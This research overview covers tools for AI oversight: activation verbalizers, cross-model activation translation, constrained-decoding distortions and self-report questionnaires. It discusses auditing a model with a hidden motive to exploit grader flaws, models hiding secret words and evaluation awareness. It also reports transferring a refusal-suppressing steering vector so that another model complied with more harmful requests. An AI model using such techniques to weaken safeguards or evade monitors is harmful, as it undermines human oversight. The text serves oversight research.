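Different verbalizers can also produce different descriptions of the same activations. For one set of Llama activations, a Llama verbalizer described the assistant as conveying growing paranoia. A verbalizer built on Ministral, a model from another family, described the assistant as playing on the user's fears to make the user more anxious. An overseer might classify the first description as being about tone and the second as being about manipulation. Li and colleagues point out that it is unclear which description, if either, is correct.

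### Evidence that verbalizers read more than the input

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own version of the shuffled facts about invented people, so that the oracles could not rely on stereotypes. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, against about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never been trained on these facts, so they must have obtained some of them from the target. The scores may be low partly because the activations contain little of this information, since Li and colleagues' probe reached only about 25% on a related dataset.

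Models that hide a secret word provide similar evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing autoencoders, without retraining, to twelve models that hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. Descriptions at positions after a good hint are weaker evidence, because the verbalizer could have worked out the word from the hint. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had the verbalizer describe how the activations of a model hiding a word differed from those of the original model. This recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

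Anthropic's auditing game is harder to interpret. An AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers during training. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the motive in 12–15% of runs with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbalizer from a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about those flaws and could have described the motive without reading it from the activations. That doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters a great deal for a report about what the model was thinking at a given moment.

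The same objection applies to the evaluation-awareness results, because the verbalizer could recognize a SWE-bench problem itself. Steering partly addresses this objection. The verbalizer mentioned evaluation more often when the researchers steered Opus 4.6's activations towards "this is a test", and less often when they steered the other way. The descriptions therefore depend to some extent on the model's state, which is necessary for a grounded report.

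### What reconstruction can and can't check

Reconstruction can show that a description carries information about an activation. It can also help rule out a secret code between verbalizer and reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. It would have fallen much more if the reconstructor had relied on a code that depended on exact wording.

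It is much less useful for checking whether a particular claim is true. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to be used for judging single claims.

Editing a description is a partial test of whether it matches something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed these mentions to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and steered the model with the difference. The model then wrote "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it about half the time. However, steering a model towards "mouse" might work even if it had never planned to write "rabbit". A stricter test is to replace the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This worked on Haiku 3.5 but did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme.

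Scoring descriptions by reconstruction error can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" halves the possibilities, so it carries 1 bit of information. But the reconstructor must still choose one direction. If it chooses left, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The average is also 2 without the description, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true and useful statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. This cut the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, with little change in how informative the descriptions were overall.

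Neither kind of training requires the verbalizer to use words with their ordinary meanings. The reconstructor learns to interpret whatever the verbalizer writes, so reconstruction error, like mutual information, doesn't depend on those meanings. A verbalizer and reconstructor that used "calm" to mean conflict could even pass the paraphrase test, because "relaxed" would work just as well. Using a verbalizer therefore replaces the target's idiolect with the verbalizer's, which comes partly from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses. To learn what "tension" means in a description, an overseer still has to put the target into known states and count how often the word appears in each, as with a self-report. The advantage is that researchers can change the verbalizer's vocabulary by rewriting its starting examples, without retraining the target.

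## Can one interpreter read the activations of many models?

If one verbalizer could read every model, overseers would check one vocabulary instead of one for each model family. Researchers have done this for some small open models, as long as the question is about a text's topic or tone. There is much less evidence that one verbalizer can read states that differ between models reading the same text, which are the states overseers want to know about.

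### Why separately trained models might be alike

The activations of two models aren't directly comparable. An activation is a list of 3,072 numbers in Llama-3.2-3B and 2,560 in Qwen3-4B, and the hundredth number in one list doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other. But both models might still arrange texts in a similar way, with football reports close to each other and far from tax guides. If they do, a function could map one arrangement onto the other.

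Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that models become more alike as they improve, because they converge on the same statistical picture of the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives two of their explanations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. Larger models are also more likely to find a solution that others share. The paper then separates the claim that models have a common structure from the claims that this structure is growing, that it describes the world accurately, and that it is related to the fundamental structure of reality. Activation alignment requires only the first claim to be true.

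*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the usual measurements overstate how similar models' activations are. Global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the whole arrangement of activations, give scores above zero even for unrelated models, and the error grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 30 layers in each model, there are 900 comparisons, so some will score well by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing, so that one model's activation for a football report might be compared with the other's for a tax guide. They then counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

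After this correction, most of the convergence between image and language models disappeared from the global measures, but agreement about neighbours remained. Researchers measure this agreement by listing the *k* nearest items to each item in both models and checking how much the lists overlap. For *n* items, the lists from two unrelated models would overlap by *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. The real models agreed well above chance on which items were close together, but not on how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that relations converge rather than distances. If the same is true between language models, a map might show that a state resembles fear without preserving how strong it is.

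Some of the similarity may come from the models' architecture rather than from the world they learned about. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so the shared transformer design accounts for a good part of the similarity. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the type of architecture predicted alignment measured by CKA better than the developer or the training data did, although a neighbour-based measure was inconclusive.

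*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that when activations have at least as many dimensions as there are sampled texts, a linear map can usually turn one model's activations on those texts into another's perfectly, even if the models have nothing in common. A perfect fit on 1,000 texts with 3,072 dimensions would therefore not show that the models are similar. Researchers have to test the map on texts they didn't use to fit it.

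### How the Universal Activation Bus works

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a shared space called the Universal Activation Bus. Each model connects to it through one encoder, which maps activations into the space, and one decoder, which maps them out. Translating directly between ten models in every direction would take 90 maps, whereas the bus needs ten encoder–decoder pairs. They built the bus from four source models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B), whose weights they left unchanged.

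Kim and colleagues first needed activations from four models that had read the same text, but models split text into tokens differently. One might split "unhappiness" after "un" and another after "unhappi". The team therefore recorded activations only at positions where all four models end a token, taking each activation from halfway through the model's layers. This gave them 1.42 million matched positions, mostly from web pages.

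Activations from different models also differ in scale, and within one model some of the numbers rise and fall together. To even this out, the researchers subtract each number's average *μ*, divide by its standard deviation *σ*, and multiply by a fixed table *W* that removes most of the correlations:

*N*(*h*) = *W* · (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*

The encoder *E* turns the normalized activation into a shared vector *z* of 3,072 numbers, and the decoder *D* turns a shared vector back into an activation. Each combines a table of weights for that model with a small network that all the models share. A translation from Llama to Qwen takes this path:

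Llama's activation → *E*(Llama) → *z* → *D*(Qwen) → estimate of Qwen's activation

Training reduces three errors together:

total error = self-reconstruction + cross-reconstruction + 0.1 × contrastive error

Self-reconstruction error is the squared difference between a model's activation and the result of passing it through that model's own encoder and decoder. For cross-reconstruction, the researchers decode Llama's shared vector with Qwen's decoder and compare the result with the activation Qwen really had for that text. Neither error forces the two models' shared vectors for one text to lie close together, which is the job of the contrastive error. In a batch of 4,096 texts, the contrastive error for text *i* and models A and B is

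−log [ exp(cos(*z*(A, *i*), *z*(B, *i*)) / 0.07) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*z*(A, *i*), *z*(B, *j*)) / 0.07) ]

where cos measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The error is small only if Model A's vector for a text is much closer to Model B's vector for the same text than to Model B's vectors for the other 4,095.

To add a model later, Kim and colleagues freeze everything they have already trained and fit only the new model's encoder and decoder. They fit these to reconstruct the model's activations and to keep its shared vector for each text close to the average of the four source models' vectors. This requires no labeled text. For OLMo-2-7B, 10,000 matched positions worked nearly as well as 100,000. Because the existing parts don't change, any tool that worked on the bus before OLMo was added still works afterwards.

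### Reusing probes, features and a verbalizer

The simplest test of the bus is retrieval. The researchers took one model's shared vector for a text and found the nearest of another model's shared vectors for 3,600 texts. When each model in turn joined as a newcomer, the nearest vector belonged to the same text at least 99.6% of the time for texts like those in training. For nine new categories of text, the nearest vector was correct 61–78% of the time, and the correct one was among the ten nearest 80–91% of the time. Many of these texts resemble each other, so some of the errors matched a text to a similar one.

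They then tried three kinds of tool:

| Tool | Without the bus | Source models, through the bus | OLMo, added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for nine properties (average AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.959 |
| Shared features (overlap between models) | – | 0.59–0.61 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 verbalizer (descriptions sorted correctly) | 95.3% | 88.2–94.4% | 84.9% |

Kim and colleagues trained one probe per property on the four source models together. These shared probes did as well as separate probes for each model, and they worked on OLMo without adjustment. The bias probe did worse on OLMo than the average suggests, scoring 0.853 there compared with at least 0.956 on the source models.

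The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few active features from a long list. Here, 32 of 32,768 features were active for each text. An overlap of 0.6 means that two models reading the same text shared about 24 of their 32 active features, where chance would give almost none. The shared features lose detail, however. Replacing a model's activation with a version rebuilt from them damaged its next-word predictions two to six times as much as using features trained for that model alone.

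The verbalizer was an existing natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Kim and colleagues connected Qwen2.5 to the bus, translated the other models' activations into its space, and used the unchanged verbalizer to describe them. A simple text classifier, trained on descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations, then assigned each new description to one of the nine categories.

OLMo's lower score comes almost entirely from one category. The classifier recognized only 6% of the descriptions of OLMo's activations on the film reviews used for the sentiment test, compared with 92–98% for the source models. Yet a probe in the shared space separated OLMo's positive reviews from its negative ones with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information had reached the shared space and was lost somewhere on the way through Qwen2.5 and its verbalizer. This is a failure of measurement invariance, and an overseer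 wouldn't have found it without known cases to test.

### What the scores leave out

Before building the bus, Kim and colleagues screened nine candidate models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B and tested retrieval among 4,096 new positions. They kept the four that scored 98.6–99.6% and dropped the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which scored 0.1–4.7%. Using Qwen as the reference gave the same split. So the bus is universal only among models that were already compatible.

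The models are also small and open-weight. The five in the main tests have 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Ten more checkpoints joined successfully, the largest with 14.8 billion, but all came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon lines that had passed the screen.

A bigger problem for overseers is that the nine properties describe the text rather than the model. The "refusal" probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones and doesn't measure whether the model refused. For "toxicity", the researchers contrasted toxic online comments with news reports, so a probe could score well by telling comments from news. A classifier that saw only the original texts sorted them into the nine categories with 79.6% accuracy. The verbalizer's descriptions were easier to sort than the texts, probably because its wording is more uniform, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

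The training may even remove what an overseer is looking for. Suppose a prompt gives Llama conflicting goals but causes no conflict in Qwen. Two of the three training errors penalize differences between models on the same text, which pushes Llama's and Qwen's shared vectors together. The third, self-reconstruction, counteracts this. For the four source models, an activation keeps about 98% or more of its variance after going into the bus and back out, so the difference might well survive. But the figure is only 73% for OLMo and 59% for Qwen3-14B, and a rare state could easily be in the part that is lost.

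A fair test would create a difference that isn't in the text. Researchers could inject Ferrara's fear vector into Llama while it processes neutral text, then check whether a probe trained on Qwen's activations detects the vector through the bus.

### "I am Qwen"

When Qwen2.5's verbalizer describes a translated Llama activation, it is describing an estimate of Qwen2.5's state, because Qwen2.5's decoder learns to produce the activation that Qwen2.5 would have had for the text. Kim and colleagues also score the descriptions by how well they rebuild Qwen2.5's own activation for the same text, so a translation that dropped everything specific to Llama would count as a success.

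In another experiment, they gave Llama and Qwen3 the same text and replaced Qwen's middle-layer activation for the last token with a translation of Llama's. Qwen's upper layers then predicted the next token. When asked to complete a sentence about which AI model it was, Llama on its own wrote that it was a human being and not an AI model, while the combination wrote "I am Qwen". When they instead passed Qwen's translated activation to Llama's upper layers, the combination began with Llama's denial and then wrote that it was a language model.

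The pattern was similar for ordinary text. Llama and Qwen predicted the same next token 67.2% of the time when run separately. The combination's prediction matched Qwen's 86.6% of the time and Llama's only 67.8%. Llama's activation supplied the content of the passage, and Qwen determined the next token.

This result is a good reason to distrust any first-person statement from a verbalizer built from a different model. If a Qwen verbalizer describes Llama as "uncertain about its own goals", the phrase may reflect how Qwen usually completes such a sentence. The result doesn't prove that Llama's activation contained nothing about Llama, because the researchers replaced only the last token's activation, and Qwen's upper layers could still draw on everything Qwen had computed for the earlier tokens.

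### A reader with one adapter per model

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses an adapter to convert one activation from the target model into a series of soft tokens, rather than into an estimate of the reading model's own activation. Soft tokens are vectors that the reading model processes as if they were words. The reading model, usually Qwen3-4B, receives them followed by a question such as "What was this person's profession?", but it doesn't receive the original text.

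The adapter first projects the activation into several slots, using a different projection for each. Learned queries then draw on these slots, and each query produces one soft token. The first stage of training changes only the adapter, which learns to make the frozen reader reproduce the text that produced the activation. In the second stage, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the reader are trained together to answer about 950,000 questions on short texts. For a new target model, the researchers can keep the reader unchanged and train only a new adapter.

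Models read another model's activations almost as well as that model read its own. The researchers compared the answers with reference answers using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.379 on its own activations, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 on the same ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For Gemma-3-4B there was no clear difference. Qwen's score fell to 0.346 when only a new adapter for Llama was trained.

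The models that Kim and colleagues' screen rejected include Gemma-3-4B and a smaller relative of Yi-1.5-34B. The verbalizer's best results came from Yi-1.5-34B itself. So the screen seems to have found the limits of a simple linear map rather than models whose activations no other model can read.

The answers are poor. Two language models judged samples of 50 answers against the original texts. For factual questions, 64–70% of answers were at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% were at least partly right about the details. One text was about Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the verbalizer wrote that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp. The automatic scores reported with the factual sample match those for Qwen3-4B reading its own activations, so the missing detail can't be due to the switch between models.

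The researchers also ran the trained reader without any activation. Training alone considerably improved its answers about qualities such as sentiment, but it still needed the activation for facts and summaries. An overseer who asks about "tone" could therefore get a plausible answer that depends little on the target model. And since the first stage trains the adapter to recover the input text, good scores may reflect only what is in that text.

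Li and colleagues had much less success when they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations directly, without an adapter to convert them first. Ministral averaged about 8% on the factual questions where Llama's own verbalizer had averaged 64%. A second method, which used a linear map between the models, gave low and inconsistent scores. Ministral usually got the topic right on texts like those in its training. Li and colleagues accept that their training may have been inadequate. The adapter's separate first stage probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, because training without it consistently gave worse results.

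### Close in geometry, useless in practice

Retrieval and reconstruction scores measure how close a translated activation is to the right one, but not whether another model can use it. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested this with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which should be easy to connect because they share an architecture and a tokenizer. A linear map from the smaller model to the larger produced activations that pointed in almost the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

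Zhang and Xin then gave the larger model 396 questions that require combining several facts, and injected the translated activations at one layer as it read. On its own, the model included the correct answer in 8.8% of its outputs:

| What the larger model received | Outputs with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the translated activation, added to its own | 9.3% |
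| The translated activation in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the right size | 0.8% |
| Random numbers of the right size | 0.0% |

The gain from adding a small amount of the translated activations could easily be chance. Replacing the model's own activations with translated ones nearly destroyed its performance. Reinserting its own activations did no harm, so the replacement procedure didn't cause the drop. The translated activations were about 80 times too small, but correcting this barely helped, so the remaining few per cent of error in direction evidently mattered a great deal.

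The test is hard to pass because the larger model had already read the whole question, so the smaller one had little to add. A model that answers under 10% of questions correctly may also be unable to use good information. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair, this task and this kind of map. Kim and colleagues found that replacing one activation with the bus usually did little harm to next-token predictions, but they left the receiving model's other activations intact, so the two results are compatible.

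This result matters more for verbalizers than for probes. A probe uses only the few directions it was trained on, so it can tolerate errors in other directions. A borrowed verbalizer, much like the larger Pythia model, has to process the whole translated activation through its own layers, so a cosine of 0.97 isn't sufficient evidence that the translation works for it.

### Which layer matches which?

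The bus pairs layers at half depth, and most earlier methods similarly match each layer with one at the same relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data decide. Their method, MATCHA, builds each layer *ℓ* of the target model from a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers:

mixture(*ℓ*) = Σⱼ *α*(*ℓ*, *j*) · *x*(*j*)

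where *x*(*j*) is the source activation at layer *j*, and the weights *α* for each target layer add up to 1. A second step converts the mixture into the target model's space. MATCHA calculates the weights anew for each prompt, by comparing the source activations with a learned query for each target layer.

They tested this on all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, with early layers matching early ones and late layers matching late ones. The translated activation was nearest to the right prompt's activation 81–85% of the time, compared with 69–76% for the best fixed pairing. Results were worse when each target layer could use only one source layer, or when the weights were the same for every prompt. Layer 14 in Llama, for example, may have no fixed counterpart in Qwen. Pairs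 that included Gemma consistently aligned less well.

Sudakov and colleagues also transferred a probe that detects whether a model's answer to a trivia question is wrong, which is closer to an overseer's concerns. Its AUROC was 0.66–0.69, better than the alternatives but far below the 0.96 that Kim and colleagues report for properties of the text. Detecting wrong answers is probably harder than recognizing a topic even within one model, so the transfer may not account for the whole gap. Still, a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 could not support an oversight report on its own.

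Their other application gives some evidence that translated activations can have the right effects. They took a steering vector that suppresses refusals in one model and transferred its effect to another, which then complied with more harmful requests than it did under any other alignment method. This is a stricter test than retrieval because the translated vector had to change behaviour. Anyone who can align two models might therefore use one to weaken the safeguards of the other.

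### Who supplies the activations?

All of these methods need a model's activations, but users of closed models such as Claude and GPT see only text. Sudakov and colleagues say their method works on open models, but on closed ones only if the developer applies it. An overseer can't get around this limit by fitting a map from a similar open model, because fitting the map also requires the closed model's activations.

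A developer would need to provide only a modest amount of data at first. If a closed model were as compatible as OLMo, its developer could connect it to the bus by supplying activations from one layer at about 10,000 text positions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* works from stored activations, so the reader's owner doesn't need to run the target model during training. But each adapter fits only one model and one layer, so the developer would have to supply new activations for each new version.

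The activations that matter for oversight come from real conversations, so sharing them raises a privacy problem. Li and colleagues recovered input text from activations, which means a developer that shares activations is in effect sharing the conversations. Sending the bus's shared vectors instead would probably not help, because the bus's decoders can rebuild most of the original activation from them.

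A developer could avoid this by running the encoder and the verbalizer itself and sending only the descriptions. The overseer would then have to trust that the activations came from the deployed model and that the developer hadn't left any descriptions out. An evaluator working inside the company could check both.

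## What is lost when every model must fill in the same form?

An overseer can give a form to any model, including closed models. The answers are easy to count but may not be comparable between models. Software that enforces the form can also produce an answer when the model would otherwise have declined. Better forms can fix some of these problems, but they can't recover information that a model never puts into its answers.

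### How software enforces a form

The simplest way to impose a schema is to describe it in the prompt. Models sometimes fail to follow such instructions, so developers also use constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would violate the schema. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this to customers. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the companies' software compiles the schema into rules that determine which tokens may come next.

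Normally, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token according to those probabilities. Under constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

*P*′(token) = *P*(token) / *Z* if the form allows the token, and 0 if it doesn't

Here *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The software repeats this step for every token until the form is complete.

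Suppose the form allows only a number, but the model gives a 98% probability to "I", the start of "I have no inner states". Then *Z* is 0.02, and the software multiplies each number's probability by 50. The number the overseer receives looks the same as one the model was certain to write.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing the form can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the form allows that answer and that the prompt and any reasoning before it stay the same. The answer's new probability is its original probability divided by the *Z* of every step, and no *Z* is greater than 1. If the form leaves out the correct answer, which might be "I can't tell" or a state that nobody listed, that answer's probability drops to zero.

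Even when the form allows the correct answer, a wrong one may gain much more. In this made-up example, the form allows only "No conflict" and "Strong conflict":

| Answer | Probability when writing freely | Probability with the form enforced |
|---|---|---|
| "No answer" | 55% | 0% |
| "No conflict" | 5% | 75% |
| "Strong conflict" | 20% | 25% |
| Anything else | 20% | 0% |

The software keeps "No" as a first word because an allowed answer begins with it. "No" has a probability of 60% and "Strong" 20%, which become 75% and 25% after scaling. If the software picks "No", the next word can only be "conflict". The enforced form therefore makes the model three times as likely to report no conflict as strong conflict, although when writing freely it is four times as likely to report strong conflict as none. The proof still holds, since the probability of "Strong conflict" rose from 20% to 25%.

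In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call token-by-token masking myopic for this reason. Other methods aim to preserve the model's own relative probabilities for whole allowed answers, which here would be 20% and 80%. Researchers can only approximate this for long outputs, but for a short list of codes, an evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate the probability of each complete code and compare them directly.

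### Two models and one scale

In another made-up case, Model A's developer trained it to discuss inner states, and Model C's developer trained it to deny having any. An overseer asks both models to rate their goal conflict from 0 to 10, once after an easy task and once after the impossible programming task. Both are in fact free of conflict after the easy task and strongly conflicted after the impossible one.

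| | After the easy task | After the impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 |
| Model C, writing freely | denial 98%, "0" 1.9%, "5" 0.1% | denial 98%, "0" 1.8%, "5" 0.2% |
| Model C, numbers only | "0" 95%, "5" 5% (average 0.25) | "0" 90%, "5" 10% (average 0.5) |

The scale rates Model A with no conflict much higher than Model C with strong conflict. Model A's rating carries the full 1 bit of information about which of the two states it is in, while Model C's carries about 0.007 bits.

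Model C's free answers also revealed almost nothing about its state, so the form didn't cause most of that loss. But the form recorded an obvious denial as a zero, which the overseer will probably read as a report of calm.

### Do numeric ratings track activations?

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) compared models' numeric ratings of their own emotional states with probe readings. The first version of the study mainly used Llama-3.2-3B in 40 ten-turn conversations. The ratings correlated at 0.40–0.76 with probe readings taken before the rating question. R², which is 1 when one quantity fully predicts the other, was 0.12–0.54 and reached about 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Martorell concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track emotional states.

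The latest version, renamed *Don't Ask*, advises against using a rating this way unless someone has shown that it tracks the model's state before the question was asked. It covers eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 ten-turn conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user and talked about subjects such as planning a move or repairing a tap. The ratings covered four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as one asking the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question, so no rating could influence a later one.

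Models tended to choose the same few digits again and again. The study therefore used the expected digit, which weights each digit *i* by its probability *p*(*i*):

expected rating = Σ *i* · *p*(*i*)

If a model gives 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, its expected rating is 5.4. If those probabilities change to 55% and 45%, the expected rating rises to 5.45, but the most likely digit is still 5. The expected rating correlated better than the most likely digit with a probe read after the question (0.44 against 0.35 for wellbeing). For focus and impulsivity, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.10.

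The study also measured each probe score before the question, averaged over the model's previous reply. To measure the effect of asking, it compared the score at the start of the answer with the score at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, and found that the question shifted the scores. The ratings were informative about the model's state after the question but didn't track its state before, which is what an overseer wants to know. Larger models were no better at reporting the earlier state.

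Steering the activations changed the ratings in the expected direction, so they are grounded to some extent. But they often reflected the wrong state. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, the rating of a state was on average more closely associated with the probe for one of the other three states than with the probe for that state. Ratings of the four states also tended to rise and fall together (an average correlation of 0.23), while the probe scores from before the question did not (−0.10). A model's rating of its own state was associated with its rating of the user's state (0.27–0.38) almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant" (0.31–0.44).

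The two versions use different conversations and different methods for building the probes, so no single change explains their different conclusions. Drift is one plausible factor. If ratings and probe scores both rise over ten turns, they will correlate even if the rating at any given turn is unrelated to the state at that turn. The later analysis adjusts for turn number.

The negative result has limits too. The probes may partly measure the tone of the text, and the probe read after the question may partly measure the digit the model is about to write. The study used one wording per state and compressed copies of the models, and did not let them reason before answering. Frontier models might do better, but the trend across model sizes does not suggest that they would.

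### Questionnaires and measurement invariance

A questionnaire averages many answers, which reduces noise. It doesn't reduce a bias that affects every answer in the same way. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested for this using pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They reversed the scores for the second kind, so that a high score always meant more extraverted, and then calculated

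agreement bias = average score on ordinary items − average score on reversed items

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that fully agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. About a million people averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's result wasn't statistically significant, since 11% of people scored at least as high.

The researchers also had the models answer a 60-item questionnaire in the roles of many different characters. People's answers fall into five groups of related items, one for each personality trait, but no model's answers did. The questionnaire therefore isn't measurement invariant between people and these models. In a later paper, Sühr and colleagues point out that a model's total scores can still look human. If a model gives the same answer to every item, the ordinary and reversed items cancel out, and its score lands near the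 middle of the scale, where human averages also lie.

An overseer needs to compare models with each other, which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did for 56 models. They assume that a trait moves answers to opposite items in opposite directions, while a bias moves them in the same direction. If *F* is a model's average answer to ordinary items, *R* its average answer to reversed items before any rescoring, and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

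trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

For example, a model might average 4.5 on items like "I worry about things" and 3.5 on items like "I keep my cool". Its trait score for anxiety is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and its bias is 4 − 3 = 1. An evaluator who used only the worry items would report 4.5, and one who used only the calm items would report 2.5 (6 − 3.5).

In a 300-item personality test, bias accounted for 81–90% of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every model's scores wouldn't remove the bias. Closed models were less biased than open ones on average, but the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed noticeably depending on which items Meyer and colleagues counted.

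High internal consistency does not rule this out. When nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' answers were consistent enough that a psychologist would normally call the test reliable. When half were reversed, consistency fell to about zero. The same happened in tests of risk-taking, where a model might prefer whichever option was labeled "B".

Refusals make comparisons harder still. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 777 questions from human scales. Claude 3.5 gave valid answers to about 50% and Gemini 2.0 to 87%, so their average scores came from different sets of questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that models refuse most often on sensitive questions about values, so the missing answers aren't a random sample. Results in other languages also differed from the English ones by 5–20% in 43 of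 the 112 categories that Xie and colleagues scored.

### A questionnaire written for language models

These problems might arise only because the questions were meant for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The items describe tendencies ("I tend to") rather than feelings, and no model refused more than 0.1% of them. Each of 25 models answered each item 30 times in separate conversations. For the seven models that provide token probabilities, the average over 30 runs matched the expected rating almost exactly. An overseer without access to probabilities can therefore get the expected rating by asking repeatedly.

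The answers fell into five consistent factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual standards. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the five factors.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Language-model judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
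| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People could see differences between the models, but the models' self-reports barely reflected them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it much more guarded. Self-reports matched verbosity best, but even there they hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

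With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the average is unlikely to be above about 0.2. Better questions therefore didn't make the self-reports accurate, which agrees with what Blandfort and Pawar found by asking models to predict their own behaviour. Contreras also found that the models' ranking when they rated statements was unrelated to their ranking when they chose what to do in a scenario (an average correlation of −0.07).

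### Forced choices and free text

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings with their free-text answers. They described a government restricting a right, then asked models either to rate their support from 1 to 5 or to write a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. The two methods agreed well for Qwen 2.5 72B but poorly for Llama 3.3 70B.

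In a small comparison with four people, no model's numeric ratings differed significantly from the human ones, but the free-text answers of nine of eleven models did, mostly by favoring more restrictions. An evaluator who used only the scale would have missed this. Some of the gap may come from how the paragraphs were coded, since two people who labelled a sample chose the same point only 56% of the time, though they were almost always within one point of each other.

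Forced answers distort comparisons between models more than they distort the models' combined answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree, with and without a one-word limit. About 95% named "oak" as the tree either way. But when the researchers ranked the models by how unusual their answers were, the rankings with and without the limit correlated at only 0.58.

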